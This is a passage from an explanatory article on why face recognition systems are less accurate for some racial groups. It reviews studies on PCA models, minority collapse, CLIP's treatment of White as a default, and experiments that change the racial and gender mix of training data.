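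Both versions reproduced the 100 faces they had learned almost perfectly. On new faces, both did better with whichever race was the majority. For each race, the researchers then compared the network's reproductions of 50 new faces with one another. In both versions, reproductions of minority faces resembled each other more than reproductions of majority faces did. Swapping the races reversed the result, so it cannot be due to Japanese faces being inherently more alike or to the Japanese photographs being worse. With a 75 to 25 mix, the network still reproduced new majority faces better, but the difference was smaller.

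O'Toole and colleagues first tested recognition by checking whether the network could tell the 100 faces it had learned from new ones. With only ten components it did this very well, and it did no better on majority faces than on minority faces. They suggest that five minority faces were too few to reveal a gap. They also suggest that race was probably the largest difference among the faces, so the first few components would already have distinguished the minority faces.

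They then added a short-term memory of 40 more faces of each race and gave it a quarter of the weight in each reproduction. The network now distinguished learned faces from new ones better for Caucasians than for Japanese. They ran this test only with a Caucasian majority because they had too few Japanese faces to do the reverse. In a later review, *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019), Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues describe the study as finding better identification of the majority, whichever race it was. But the study showed the advantage switching with the majority race only for the quality and similarity of the reproductions.

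A companion study shows how easily a network picks up race without any labels. In *Classifying Faces by Race and Sex Using an Autoassociative Memory*, O'Toole, Abdi and colleagues (1991) trained the same kind of network on 40 Caucasian and 40 Japanese faces and examined the first seven components. For a given component, they set a cut-off halfway between the two groups' averages and classified each face by which side it fell on. The second component alone identified race correctly for 88.6% of 167 faces, and the first did so for 74.8%. No single component was enough to classify faces by sex, but a sum of four reached 74.3% accuracy.

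The companion study used a balanced set of training faces, so skew did not create its race component. This agrees with the three-number example, in which skin tone is strongest when the two groups have equal shares of the data. But neither the study nor the example isolates skin tone. The researchers processed the pictures before training to bring out lines, which removes much of the shading, and the component probably also reflects face shape. In the example, "skin tone" could stand for any average difference between the two groups.

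### Easy to notice, hard to tell apart

People who show the other-race effect are worse at recognizing individual faces of another race, yet the psychologist Daniel Levin found that they are faster at finding an other-race face among own-race faces than the reverse. He proposed that people encode race when they see an other-race face, and so encode less of the detail that identifies the individual. Biased networks are commonly thought to do something similar, learning skin tone while losing the differences between members of the minority.

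Haque and Cottrell (2005), in *Modeling the Other-race Advantage with PCA*, showed that principal components can produce both findings without special treatment of race. They equalised the brightness and contrast of images of 44 Caucasian and four Asian faces, computed components from them, and kept the top 20. The model was then shown ten new faces of each race and tested on picking them out from a set of 20 faces of each race. It classified a face as familiar if its components were close enough to those of the faces it had been shown.

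Over 50 runs with different random faces, the model wrongly recognised 21% of the new Caucasian faces and 42% of the new Asian ones. The researchers measured performance with d′, the distance in standard deviations between the scores of studied and new faces, which was 0.58 higher for Caucasian faces. When they trained the model on 44 Asian and four Caucasian faces instead, d′ was 0.73 higher for Asian faces. With 24 of each, the difference was 0.3 and not statistically significant. The advantage in recognition therefore reversed when the majority group changed, which the 1991 study could not test.

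They then fitted a bell curve to the training faces along each component and used these curves to measure how unusual each new face was. Minority faces were significantly more unusual, whichever race was the minority. A face can therefore stand out from the collection while being hard to distinguish from others of its own group. In the three-number example at a 5% share, minority faces lie 2.85 units from the average skin tone of the collection and majority faces only 0.15. That distance makes minority faces easy to find, but it is the same for all of them, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

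### When the minority is easier to recognise

Standing out can also make minority faces easier to recognise. In the 2002 study *Face recognition algorithms and the other-race effect*, Furl, Phillips and O'Toole compared several classes of algorithm and found that some of those that learned from a skewed collection recognised minority faces more accurately than majority faces. These algorithms used features optimised to encode the particular faces they had learned. The minority faces probably occupied a sparsely filled region of the feature space, so each had few close neighbours that could be mistaken for it, provided the algorithm kept enough components to separate them.

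Algorithms in the same study did favour the majority when their training also reshaped the space to emphasise distinctions useful for telling majority faces apart. Cavazos and colleagues report that models with preset features, which did not depend on the training faces, showed no racial bias. So a skewed collection disadvantages the minority only when it affects which features are chosen, and those features are too few or too closely adapted to the majority to separate minority faces well.

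Results from working systems of that period were similarly mixed. Cavazos and colleagues cite a 2004 test in which non-Caucasian people were easier for three algorithms to recognise than Caucasian people. The three best entrants in a 2004–2006 competition also did better on non-Caucasian faces, except those of African Americans. These results contradict any simple rule that a group with fewer images must be harder to recognise, although the tests do not establish what the algorithms had trained on.

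The task also matters, because a gender classifier does not need to tell two women apart, and losing the differences between them may not hurt its accuracy. *Angry facial expressions bias gender categorization in children and adults* compared models that guessed gender from principal components, from related statistical features or from hand-designed measurements. Only one model did worse on Chinese than on Caucasian faces, by 15 percentage points, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. Two others did about 17 points better on Chinese faces. With so many models, a few differences of this size could arise by chance, so these results give little support to a gap in either direction.

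### What labels add

Principal components depend only on how much the images vary. A deep network is also trained on labels, so it can discard a large difference that does not help with its task and keep a small one that does. Skin tone helps little in telling men from women, but it is useful for telling individuals apart, since two people with very different skin tones are unlikely to be the same person.

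How useful skin tone is depends on which comparisons the loss contains. Some face recognition systems learn from pairs of photographs, with a loss that pulls together the embeddings of the same person and pushes apart those of different people. If 5% of the photographs in a collection show minority faces, 90.25% of random pairs contain two majority faces, 9.5% contain one face from each group, and only 0.25% contain two minority faces. Skin tone helps with the mixed pairs, which are 38 times as common as the pairs that require fine distinctions within the minority. If the two groups were equal in size, mixed pairs would be only twice as common.

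The share of minority pairs is p², so this is another cause of the second-order effect derived earlier. A developer can easily avoid it by deliberately choosing the most confusable pairs, many of which would show two people from the same group. Small batches make the problem worse. In a random batch of 32 photographs of different people, a minority photograph has a 20% chance of being the only one from its group if the group's share is 5%, and a 73% chance if it is 1%. A photograph that is the only one from its group does not help the model learn to distinguish members of the minority from each other at that step.

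Other systems treat each person in the training set as a separate label, which creates much stronger pressure to learn the differences within the minority. Suppose a collection has 20,000 people with 50 photographs each, and 1,000 of them belong to the minority. A network that could recognise only that a face belonged to the minority would have to spread its probability evenly over 1,000 people. Its loss on each minority photograph would be −log(1/1,000), or 6.9. This would add 0.35 to the average loss, enough for training to strongly favour learning to tell these people apart.

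A network of this kind should therefore learn the minority faces in its own training set reasonably well. It is more likely to fail on minority people outside that set, because it learned which features distinguish individuals by training on 1,000 minority people and 19,000 others. It would still partly distinguish minority faces, but a user would notice a higher rate of false matches among them.

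### Minority collapse

In one setting, deep networks provably lose all distinctions between rare labels. When training continues long after a network labels all its training images correctly, the embeddings of images with the same label tend to shrink towards a single point, and the points for different labels tend to spread out evenly. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and named it neural collapse. It holds when every label has the same number of images.

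In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021), Fang, He and colleagues studied what happens when some labels are much rarer than others. They simplified the problem by letting training choose each image's embedding directly, as though the layers below the classification head could produce any output. They proved that when there is a fixed limit on the size of the embeddings and the head's weights, the weights for different rare labels converge as the ratio of common to rare images grows. The network then gives all the rare labels the same score. They called this minority collapse and later observed it in experiments with real networks.

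A short calculation shows why there is a threshold. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus two penalties:

(λ_W / 2) × (sum of the squared weights in the head) + (λ_H / 2) × (average squared length of the embeddings).

Take two rare labels, each with a share s of the images, whose embeddings and weights currently coincide. To separate them, training can move their embeddings apart by a small amount a in opposite directions, and their weights by b. This lowers the average loss by about 2s × ab. It adds λ_W b² + λ_H s a² to the penalties, and for a given value of ab the smallest possible addition is 2ab × √(s λ_W λ_H). Separating the labels pays only if

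s > λ_W × λ_H.

If both penalties are 0.05, two labels merge when each has less than 0.25% of the images. In a collection with two common and two rare labels, the rare labels merge when each common label has more than 199 times as many images as each rare one. Halving both penalties raises that ratio to 799. When the rare labels' share of the images is just above the threshold, they are distinct but still close together.

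The formula also helps to explain a dispute over whether minority collapse needs regularisation, the general name for such penalties. In *Imbalance Trouble* (2022), Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues studied the same simplified model as the penalties shrink towards zero. In that limit, the rare labels stay distinct at any finite ratio, although the even spacing of neural collapse disappears. The two results are compatible because the threshold is near zero when λ_W and λ_H are. Hong and Ling later derived a sharp threshold for the version with penalties.

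In practice the distinction is less clear. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that real networks end up further from the predicted arrangement as the imbalance grows, so training may stop before a network separates its rare labels, even if it would eventually do so. However, the penalties in use are often tiny. If λ_W and λ_H were both 0.0005, a common setting for penalties on weights, labels would merge only if they made up less than one in four million images. This figure is only a rough guide, because real networks penalise the weights in every layer and seldom penalise the embeddings directly. Even so, it makes complete collapse an unlikely explanation for errors on a group that supplies 5% of the images.

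### A rare group is not a rare label

Minority collapse applies to labelled classes, and racial groups are usually not labelled. In a gender classifier, neural collapse would pull every woman's embedding towards one point, regardless of race. The differences among Black women and among White women would both disappear, without affecting the classifier's accuracy on its training images.

In face recognition, each person is a label, so minority collapse depends on the number of photographs per person. All 20,000 people in the earlier collection have 50 photographs, so the threshold applies equally to minority and majority people. Minority collapse would affect a racial group disproportionately only if its members had fewer photographs each. In Wu and Bowyer's test set, Asian women were scarce but had more than five times as many images each as White men. If a network were trained on that set,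 the White men would be closer to the threshold.

The theory applies more directly to networks that assign skin tones or racial categories, because a scarce group is then a rare label. Two dark tones with few examples could receive nearly the same scores even though a person can tell them apart. For other tasks, minority collapse is mainly an analogy. It shows that erasing distinctions between rare classes can improve the training objective, but the theory lets embeddings vary freely, so it leaves out what matters most for a racial group, which is how well features learned from some faces carry over to others.

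### How tightly networks pack each race

A more direct test is to measure the embeddings of real networks. *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (Tian, Xie and colleagues, 2021) does this for VGG-Face, a 16-layer face recognition network. Of the people in its training set whose photographs were still available, 87.2% were White, 9.7% Black and 2.3% Asian.

The researchers selected 100 new people of each race. They kept the trained network fixed and gave it a new head, which they trained on 100 photographs of each person. The new head's training data was balanced, so any racial gap would have to come from the embedding or the photographs themselves. The network correctly identified 77.6% of other photographs of the same people. It did significantly better on White faces than on Asian faces. It also did better on White faces than on Black faces, but this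 gap was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

Tian and colleagues then compared the embeddings within each race. White faces were the least similar to one another and lay furthest from the average of all the faces. Faces further from the average were also easier to identify, with a correlation of 0.58. White faces were therefore spread out while the others were bunched together, as expected if the model loses differences among minority faces.

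The distances need not contradict Haque and Cottrell's finding that minority faces lay further from the centre, because the two studies measured from different centres. Haque and Cottrell used the centre of a skewed training set, which lies close to the majority. Tian and colleagues used the average of test faces with equal numbers from each race. That average is not weighted towards any group in the same way, so the distance from it depends more on how widely a group is spread.

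Two results fit the account less well. Black faces were more tightly bunched than Asian faces, although the training set had about four times as many Black people, so group share alone cannot explain the bunching. The network still identified Black faces no worse than Asian ones, which bunching alone cannot explain. A correlation of 0.58 also leaves about two thirds of the variation in accuracy unexplained. The researchers' experiments with networks trained on one race give stronger evidence that training data matters, because they changed the data directly.

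The same network that packs the races differently also separates them. In the embeddings that Tian and colleagues measured, faces of each race formed a cluster. *Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races* traced this separation through VGG-Face and found that it emerged in the later layers, after the early ones had processed simpler features. The network was trained only to identify people, without racial labels. Race helps to narrow down who a person is, so a network can learn it whether or not its training data is balanced.

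### White as the unmarked default

CLIP judges how well a sentence fits a picture, so the same problem can also be studied through the descriptions it chooses. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (2022), Wolfe and Caliskan had CLIP choose between "a photo of a person" and descriptions that named a race or ethnicity. It chose the plain description 47.9% of the time for White people and at most 5% of the time for people who were Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian or Latino.

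The model thus treats White as the default and race as a distinguishing feature of everyone else. The scarcity of other groups in the images could contribute, because a rare feature helps more to distinguish the images that have it. But the captions are at least as plausible a cause. People writing in English often mention that someone is Black or Asian but leave out that someone is White, and a model trained on their captions would learn this habit even if the images showed equal numbers of each group.

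Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how similar the embeddings within each social group were to one another. The ten most self-similar groups all consisted of children under 10 or people over 70, and six of the ten were female. Age clearly mattered more than race at the top of this list, so scarce racial groups are not always the most self-similar. The result does not rule out an effect of skew, because young children do look more alike than adults in some respects. The preference for the word "person" is good evidence that CLIP's embeddings encode race, but not that CLIP confuses individuals of the same race.

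### Rebalancing after the embedding is fixed

If this account is right and training has already discarded the differences within a minority, developers who reuse the embedding would not recover them by using balanced data at a later stage. Dullerud, Roth and colleagues tested this in *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?*, a 2022 study of metric learning, which trains an embedding so that distance reflects similarity.

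Researchers trained embeddings on imbalanced data and judged each group's part of the embedding space by how close together images with the same label lay, how far apart different labels lay, and how evenly the images filled the space. The embeddings were worse for minority groups, and the gap carried over to classifiers built on them, even when the researchers rebalanced the classifiers' training data.

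Their remedy, PARADE, trains the embedding to be less correlated with a sensitive attribute, and it reduced the gaps. In the three-number example, deleting skin tone from a finished two-component embedding would not help the minority, whose faces would still be identical to one another. Discouraging the model from using skin tone during training could help, because it would free a component for the minority's own trait. A new head cannot recover that trait, even when trained on balanced data, because it receives only the numbers the embedding kept.

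## What happens when the racial mix of the training data is changed

Balancing the data is too late once an embedding has lost the differences within a minority. Changing the racial mix before training starts is a more direct test. Such experiments bear on whether skewed data can create an accuracy gap and whether removing the skew removes the gap. Skewed data could create a gap, yet removing the skew could still leave one if gaps also have other causes.

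Most of the experiments train on BUPT-Balancedface, which has 7,000 people in each of four racial categories, and test on RFW. For each category, RFW has 3,000 pairs of photographs of one person and 3,000 pairs showing two people of the same race, so random guessing is 50% accurate. Wang, Zhang and Deng, who made RFW, deliberately chose difficult pairs (*Meta Balanced Network for Fair Face Recognition*, 2022). Error rates on RFW are therefore useful for comparing training sets but far too high to describe ordinary use.

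### Networks trained on one race

In *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019) trained one copy of a small network on White faces and another on Black faces. They measured the share of same-person pairs each network accepted at a false match rate of 1%.

| Training faces | Tested on White faces | Tested on Black faces |
|---|---|---|
| White | 79.2% | 34.3% |
| Black | 28.9% | 84.3% |

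Training on the other race lowered scores by about 50 points for both groups of test faces. But the White faces came from one photographic collection and the Black faces from another, so networks tested on the other race were also tested on unfamiliar photographs. The collections also differed in size, with 336 White people and over 10,000 Black people. When the researchers tested both networks on White faces from RFW, the one trained on Black faces did about 22% worse than the one trained on White faces. The equivalent loss in the table is 64%, so the unfamiliar photographs probably account for much of that loss.

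Kolla and Savadamuthu avoided this problem in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* by taking all their training faces from BUPT-Balancedface. These are the accuracies on RFW:

| Training faces | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 89.8% | 78.8% | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| Asian | 71.3% | 89.2% | 81.2% | 79.7% |
| Caucasian | 74.5% | 77.7% | 92.4% | 84.3% |
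| Indian | 73.9% | 78.4% | 83.9% | 88.4% |

For each race, the network trained on that race had the lowest error rate. The error rate on African faces was 10% after training on African faces and 26% to 29% after training on any other race.

Gwilliam and colleagues had earlier found a less consistent pattern with the same datasets in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. Their network recognised Asian faces better after training on Caucasian faces (76.4%) than after training on Asian ones (71.8%), and Indian faces showed a similar reversal. Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in the training photographs than in the test ones, which could have made the training less useful. Kolla and Savadamuthu cropped and aligned every face, which may have removed this mismatch. However, Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023), in *Evaluation of targeted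 dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, still found the pattern after controlling for face size, so the photographs may differ in other ways.

### Algorithms from East Asia and the West

Developers in different parts of the world probably train on more local faces, so comparing their algorithms provides a rough natural experiment. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues (2009) combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one and five from East Asian countries into another. At the low false match rates that most security systems need, the Western combination recognised Caucasian faces more accurately than East Asian faces, and the East Asian combination recognised East Asian faces more accurately. Over the full range of false match rates, both were more accurate on Caucasian faces, but the difference was far larger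 for the Western combination.

Both combinations of algorithms compared the same photographs. Poor photographs of one race could explain an advantage that both shared, but not why the size or direction of the advantage depended on where the algorithms came from.

NIST's 2019 test found a similar pattern, in which algorithms developed in the United States had high false match rates for Asian faces but some developed in Asia did not. Patrick Grother, who led the study, called this an encouraging sign that "more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes", but NIST did not investigate the cause. Developers also choose and adjust their algorithms using test photographs, which are likely to be local as well, so a company's location is only an indirect measure of its training data.

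### Leaving out one race

Kolla and Savadamuthu also trained networks on three of the four races. The table compares these networks' accuracy on the missing race with the accuracy achieved by training on all four.

| Race left out | Accuracy on that race | Fall | Standard deviation across races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1.13 |
| African | 83.1% | 11.8 points | 5.85 |
| Asian | 85.6% | 8.8 points | 4.74 |
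| Caucasian | 92.1% | 4.9 points | 1.10 |
| Indian | 92.1% | 3.4 points | 1.85 |

Leaving out African faces did the most damage. The researchers attribute this to African faces being the least similar to those of the other three races, whereas Indian faces are fairly similar to Caucasian ones. The harm to a group from being scarce in the training data thus depends on how well features learned from other faces apply to it.

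These accuracies use a separate threshold for each race, which hides part of the harm. The network trained without African faces averaged 91.7% with separate thresholds but only 86.6% with a single threshold for everyone. The network trained on all four races lost just 0.3 points with a single threshold. Kolla and Savadamuthu also calculated the threshold that would give each race a false match rate of 0.1%. These thresholds were similar after balanced training, but the Caucasian threshold differed noticeably from the others after training on MS1MV3, which is 76.3% Caucasian. Skewed training can therefore produce the kind of gap in false matches that NIST measures at a shared threshold, and balanced training can reduce it.

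Leaving out Caucasian faces hardly changed the standard deviation. They had been the easiest, so a 4.9-point drop in accuracy brought them close to the rest. *Frequency Matters* (Huber, Boutros and Damer, 2025) repeated the experiment with a different network and found that leaving out Caucasian faces lowered the measured bias. In both studies, average accuracy was higher with all four races than with any one missing.

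### Equal shares narrow the gap

Wang, Zhang and Deng tested the second claim by training one copy of a network on CASIA-WebFace, which is 85% lighter-skinned, and another on a balanced set. They describe the test groups as skin tones, from I (lightest) to IV, but the test set is a renamed copy of RFW, whose groups are racial categories.

| Test group | CASIA-WebFace | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
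| Tone I | 92.2% | 93.9% |
| Tone II | 84.0% | 90.6% |
| Tone III | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| Tone IV | 84.9% | 91.0% |

With the balanced training set, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups fell from 8.2 points to 3.3. Balance may not explain all of the improvement, because the balanced set was also larger, with 14,000 people instead of 10,000 and 590,000 images instead of 500,000. Accuracy for the lightest-skinned group rose even though the number of images of that group fell from roughly 425,000 to 150,000. Either the new photographs were better in some other way, or training on darker-skinned faces helped the network recognise lighter-skinned ones.

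A second experiment kept the size of the training set roughly constant and varied only each group's share of the images. When Tone I had 40% of the images and each other group had 20%, accuracy was 89.7% for Tone I and 84.2% for Tone IV. When the shares were 70% and 10%, the accuracies were 90.7% and 83.0%. Halving the darkest group's share in this way widened the gap from 5.5 to 7.7 points. Most of the gap was already present with the 40% and 20% shares, though that split was also uneven.

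Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap left after balanced training may mean that dark skin is inherently difficult to recognise. Hong and colleagues warn against this conclusion because photographs of different groups differ in quality, lighting and pose. Another uncertainty is that RFW's difficult pairs were chosen using a network's similarity scores, so they may not be equally difficult for every group.

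Wang and colleagues also took a network trained on BUPT-Globalface, the set that roughly follows the world's population, and tested it on degraded pictures. They covered parts of faces, darkened the images and added random noise. Accuracy fell for both Tones I and IV, and the gap between them grew. On unaltered pictures the gap was 3.5 points overall, but 6.6 points for faces turned more than 45° from the camera and 6.8 for people under 25.

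They conclude that darker-skinned faces are more sensitive to difficult conditions. A simpler explanation is that difficult conditions could multiply the error rates for all skin tones by the same factor. The network's error rate was 2.6% for Tone I and 6.1% for Tone IV, so doubling both rates would also double the gap between them. Either way, a skewed network can look fairly even across skin tones on clear portraits and much less even on poor pictures.

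### A bigger skewed collection can beat a balanced one

A developer seldom chooses between two collections that differ only in racial mix. BUPT-Globalface, for example, has about 50% more images than BUPT-Balancedface and over a third more people. With the same network and training loss, Wang and colleagues obtained these results:

| Test group | Globalface | Balancedface |
|---|---|---|
| Tone I | 97.4% | 96.2% |
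| Tone II | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| Tone III | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Tone IV | 93.9% | 94.0% |

Training on the balanced set made accuracy more even across groups, but almost entirely by lowering it for the three groups that were ahead. Tone IV gained only 0.1 points.

The benefit of a larger training set is even clearer in the network that Kolla and Savadamuthu trained on MS1MV3. Only about 130,000 of MS1MV3's 5 million images show Indians, fewer than half as many as in the balanced set, yet the network was 97.3% accurate on Indian faces, compared with 95.5% after balanced training. The standard deviation of accuracy across races was nearly the same for both networks (1.16 and 1.13). However, the error rate for the worst group was 3.7 times that for the best group after training on MS1MV3, compared with 1.9 times after balanced training.

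Part of this high accuracy may be spurious because, as Huber and colleagues point out, MS1MV3 derives from a celebrity collection that shares people with RFW. *DenseFace* (2026) avoids this overlap by using networks trained on WebFace4M and WebFace12M, two large, skewed collections. Their accuracy on RFW varied between races as little as that of networks trained on BUPT-Balancedface, or less. However, the comparison uses the standard deviation, which tends to shrink as errors become rarer, so it does not show that the ratios between the groups' error rates were smaller.

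### Eighty-nine racial mixes

Gwilliam and colleagues argued that, for a collection of fixed size, an unequal racial mix can be fairer than equal shares. They trained networks on 89 mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs of each person. With equal shares, the variance of accuracy across the four races was 13.5. When African faces made up 30% and the other three races 23.3% each, the variance fell to 8.2, while average accuracy stayed at 74.8%.

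The study's other results weaken this comparison. The variance was 10.4 with 26.7% African faces and 12.2 with 28.3%, so it fluctuated between very similar mixes. The training sets were also small. Accuracy for every race was between 70% and 82% in all the mixes close to equal shares, whereas Kolla and Savadamuthu reached 94% to 97% with all of BUPT-Balancedface. Gwilliam and colleagues report that training on African faces alone gave more even results than balanced training, but Kolla and Savadamuthu found that it gave a standard deviation four times as large.

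The same results also show what happened when a race's share doubled. The first column of figures averages the twelve mixes in which that race made up 20% of the people and every other race made up at least 20%. The second column comes from the one mix in which that race made up 40% and the others 20% each.

| Race tested | Accuracy at 20% | Accuracy at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| African | 71.5% | 74.5% |
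| Asian | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Caucasian | 79.5% | 81.4% |
| Indian | 74.5% | 74.3% |

Adding African and Caucasian faces to the training data improved results for those groups, but doubling the number of Asian or Indian faces made no visible difference. Results for similar mixes often differed by a point, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The mismatch between the training and test photographs of Asian and Indian people may again explain the lack of improvement. If so, collecting more of the same photographs would do little for these groups, however scarce they were in the training data.

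Accuracy was most even across racial groups when the training data was 25% African and 75% Asian, with no Caucasian or Indian faces. Average accuracy was highest with a mix of 75% African and 25% Caucasian. Neither mix is plausible for training a general system, which shows the risk of choosing training data by a single metric.

Another experiment compared adding new people with adding more photographs of people already in the training data. The researchers started with 2,500 people of each race and ten photographs per person, then added 12,500 photographs of one race. Adding five photographs of each existing person nearly always raised accuracy more than adding ten photographs each of 1,250 new people. Khan and Fu found instead that the number of people mattered more, but their networks assigned racial categories and did not have to recognise individuals. Ten photographs may also be too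 few to learn how one person's face varies.

### Whether equal numbers are a real balance

Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* that having an equal number of people in each racial category does not make a dataset balanced. In their view, some people show a category's typical features more strongly and therefore contribute more to accuracy on it. They used a classifier to score every photograph for each category and averaged the scores for each person. They then repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring person from whichever category had the lowest average score.

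Selectively removing people from the training data left unequal numbers of people in each racial group but made the groups' scores more equal. In tests with over 65 networks, the researchers removed between 3.5% and 50% of the people. These networks were fairer and more accurate than those trained after random removals of the same size, and some matched or exceeded the accuracy of networks trained on the full set.

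The result weakens the argument that skew cannot explain the gaps that remain after "balanced" training, because the data was not fully balanced. But the method removes people near the borders of each racial category, which makes the categories more stereotyped. Khan and Fu had already found that datasets define some racial categories narrowly. Models trained without unusual faces would score higher on a test set with equally narrow categories, and that test set could hide new errors on the kinds of people the method removes.

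### The same question for men and women

Gender is a useful comparison because researchers can balance it without defining races. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained networks 42 times, using two datasets, three loss functions and seven subsets with different mixes of men and women. Networks trained on gender-balanced data still recognised men more accurately than women in 22 of 24 comparisons.

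These results are for Caucasian faces with the most accurate combination of dataset and loss. They show the share of same-person pairs accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. All five training sets had the same number of people and the same number of images.

| Women in training set | Men | Women | Men's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 94.9% | 4.6 points |
| 25% | 99.2% | 96.5% | 2.7 points |
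| 50% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 1.8 points |
| 75% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 1.0 point |
| 100% | 90.9% | 97.7% | −6.8 points |

Changing the mix of men and women in the training data could widen, narrow or reverse the gap in how well the network recognised them. With equal shares, the network still recognised men better. Going from 50% to 75% women narrowed the gap, mostly by making the network worse at recognising men. With this combination of dataset and loss, 75% women gave the smallest gap on all four groups of test faces. According to the paper's abstract, a mostly male training set minimises the gap, but the paper's tables and conclusion contradict this.

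Deleting images to balance a dataset can also lower scores for the smaller group. The full dataset had 59,563 men and 22,499 women. In the stronger system, removing the surplus men lowered the score for Caucasian women from 99.4% to 99.1%, because photographs of men were helping the network to recognise women. With a simpler loss function, the smaller, balanced set did better than the full one.

### When one group's faces help another

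Hong and colleagues studied the effect of collecting more data from one group, as a developer might do after a critical audit. They began with training sets of a single race, added people from a chosen race and retrained. They repeated this with three datasets and three networks. They measured the probability that a same-person pair gets a higher similarity score than a different-person pair, a measure that doesn't depend on any threshold.

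Adding faces of any race improved the results for every race. The group with the worst initial results benefited most from added faces of its own race. In BUPT-Balancedface, adding African faces narrowed the largest gap between races, while adding Caucasian faces widened it, even when the initial set contained no Caucasians.

The advantage of training on a group's own faces shrank as the initial set grew. This suggests that the racial mix might matter less in very large collections, but Hong and colleagues could not test that. They note that Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, trains on 30 billion images, whereas their largest training group had 5,000 people with 18 photographs each.

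Adding minority faces to the training data can improve accuracy on majority faces, even when they replace majority faces. In *MIME*, Chari, Ba and colleagues (2022) trained networks to classify gender from light-skinned faces, then replaced some of those faces with dark-skinned ones, keeping the total number of faces the same. With 10% dark-skinned faces, accuracy on light-skinned people rose by about 1.5%. Larger shares eventually lowered it.

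The researchers explain this with a simple classifier that places a single dividing line between two labels. Examples near the line are more useful for placing it than those far away, which are easy to classify. If one group has more examples near the line, adding some of those examples can make the line more accurate for both groups, provided that both need nearly the same line. When the researchers trained a network to sort chickens by sex and replaced some of the chicken images with images of humans, accuracy on chickens fell.

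Chari and colleagues use "minority" to mean the group that is harder to classify, whatever its share of the data. Their evidence for a benefit is weaker than it may seem, because a trial counted as a success if any of several shares of dark-skinned faces beat a share of zero. Random variation alone would often produce a success under that rule. Four of the five trials succeeded, and the average gain across all five was 0.7 points. The study is better evidence that including a modest share of minority faces does not harm performance on the majority than that it reliably improves it.

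### Artificial faces

Training on artificial faces has had mixed results so far, although developers can generate as many faces of each group as they like, which should make balancing a dataset easy. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of artificial training sets, compares published results on RFW and finds that networks did best on Caucasian faces whichever dataset they were trained on. Those trained on artificial faces typically did worst on African faces, while those trained on real ones did worst on Asian faces. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) used a test set that balances head pose, brightness and image quality, and found a larger racial gap after training on artificial faces than after training on real ones.

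Karpukhin and colleagues report more even results across groups after training on their own nearly balanced set, though its faces may still be less varied for some groups. Differences in variety could explain why artificial faces help in some studies and widen the gap in others, but properly testing this would require changing the number of faces in each group separately from their variety.

### Amplification without imbalance

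A classifier can also favour one label when its training labels are perfectly balanced. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, define bias amplification for two labels as

B = (share of examples given label 1) − (share that truly have label 1).

Amplification may be unavoidable when labels are imbalanced. Suppose 75% of examples have label 1, and a single feature separates the two labels by only half a standard deviation. The feature is so uninformative that label 1 is nearly always the more likely label, so the most accurate possible classifier gives it to about 99% of examples, and B is 0.24. When each label has half the examples, B is zero for the most accurate classifier.

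Training does not always find that classifier. Leino and colleagues simulated data with balanced labels, one strong feature for each label, and many weak features that all pointed to label 1. The weak features were only slightly informative, so they should have received small weights, but gradient descent on too few examples gave them too much weight, and together they biased predictions towards label 1. The effect faded as the number of examples grew from 100 to 1,000. In a real network that predicted whether people had labelled a face "attractive", removing such features eliminated 95% of the bias.

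This work concerns labels, so it doesn't show that a racial gap will appear in balanced data. Leino and colleagues also cite a racial example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where pictures of basketball included Black and White people about equally often. Of the pictures that a network classified as basketball, 78% included Black people and 44% included White people. White people appeared in 90% of the basketball pictures it misclassified. A likely reason is that Black people were scarcer under other labels, which made their presence a clue to basketball. Balancing one label at a time would not remove that clue.

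### Sufficient in extreme cases, but not the only cause

Extreme skew is enough to create a racial gap. In Kolla and Savadamuthu's experiment, Caucasian faces had an advantage of 13.0 points over African faces when the training set contained no African faces, and 2.1 points when it contained equal numbers of both. Moderate skew has a smaller and less predictable effect. Extra Asian and Indian faces, for example, did not improve accuracy. Networks trained on equal numbers of people still had a gap, which could come from the test pairs, the faces themselves, or differences in variety and photo quality that equal numbers don't remove. Gwilliam and colleagues conclude that balancing the data can help produce even results but is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for them.

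## Causes other than the make-up of the training data

Lighting, cameras, hairstyles, decision thresholds and the test photographs could contribute to the accuracy gaps that remain after balanced training. More training photographs of a minority group would help with only some of these causes.

### What more data can fix

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's error rate into three parts. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make because the inputs lack information. If a photograph is completely black, for example, no network can recognise the person in it. Bias, which here has a purely statistical meaning, is the error that arises when the models' majority vote differs from the best possible prediction,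 often because the type of model is too simple. Variance is the error that arises because individual models, having learned from different samples, depart from that majority vote. For each group,

error = noise + bias + variance,

and the gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. When predictions are simply right or wrong, the formula also needs weights, since a model that departs from a mistaken majority vote can be right.

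More training data mainly reduces variance. Chen and colleagues describe a group's error with n training examples as

error(n) = α × n^(−β) + δ,

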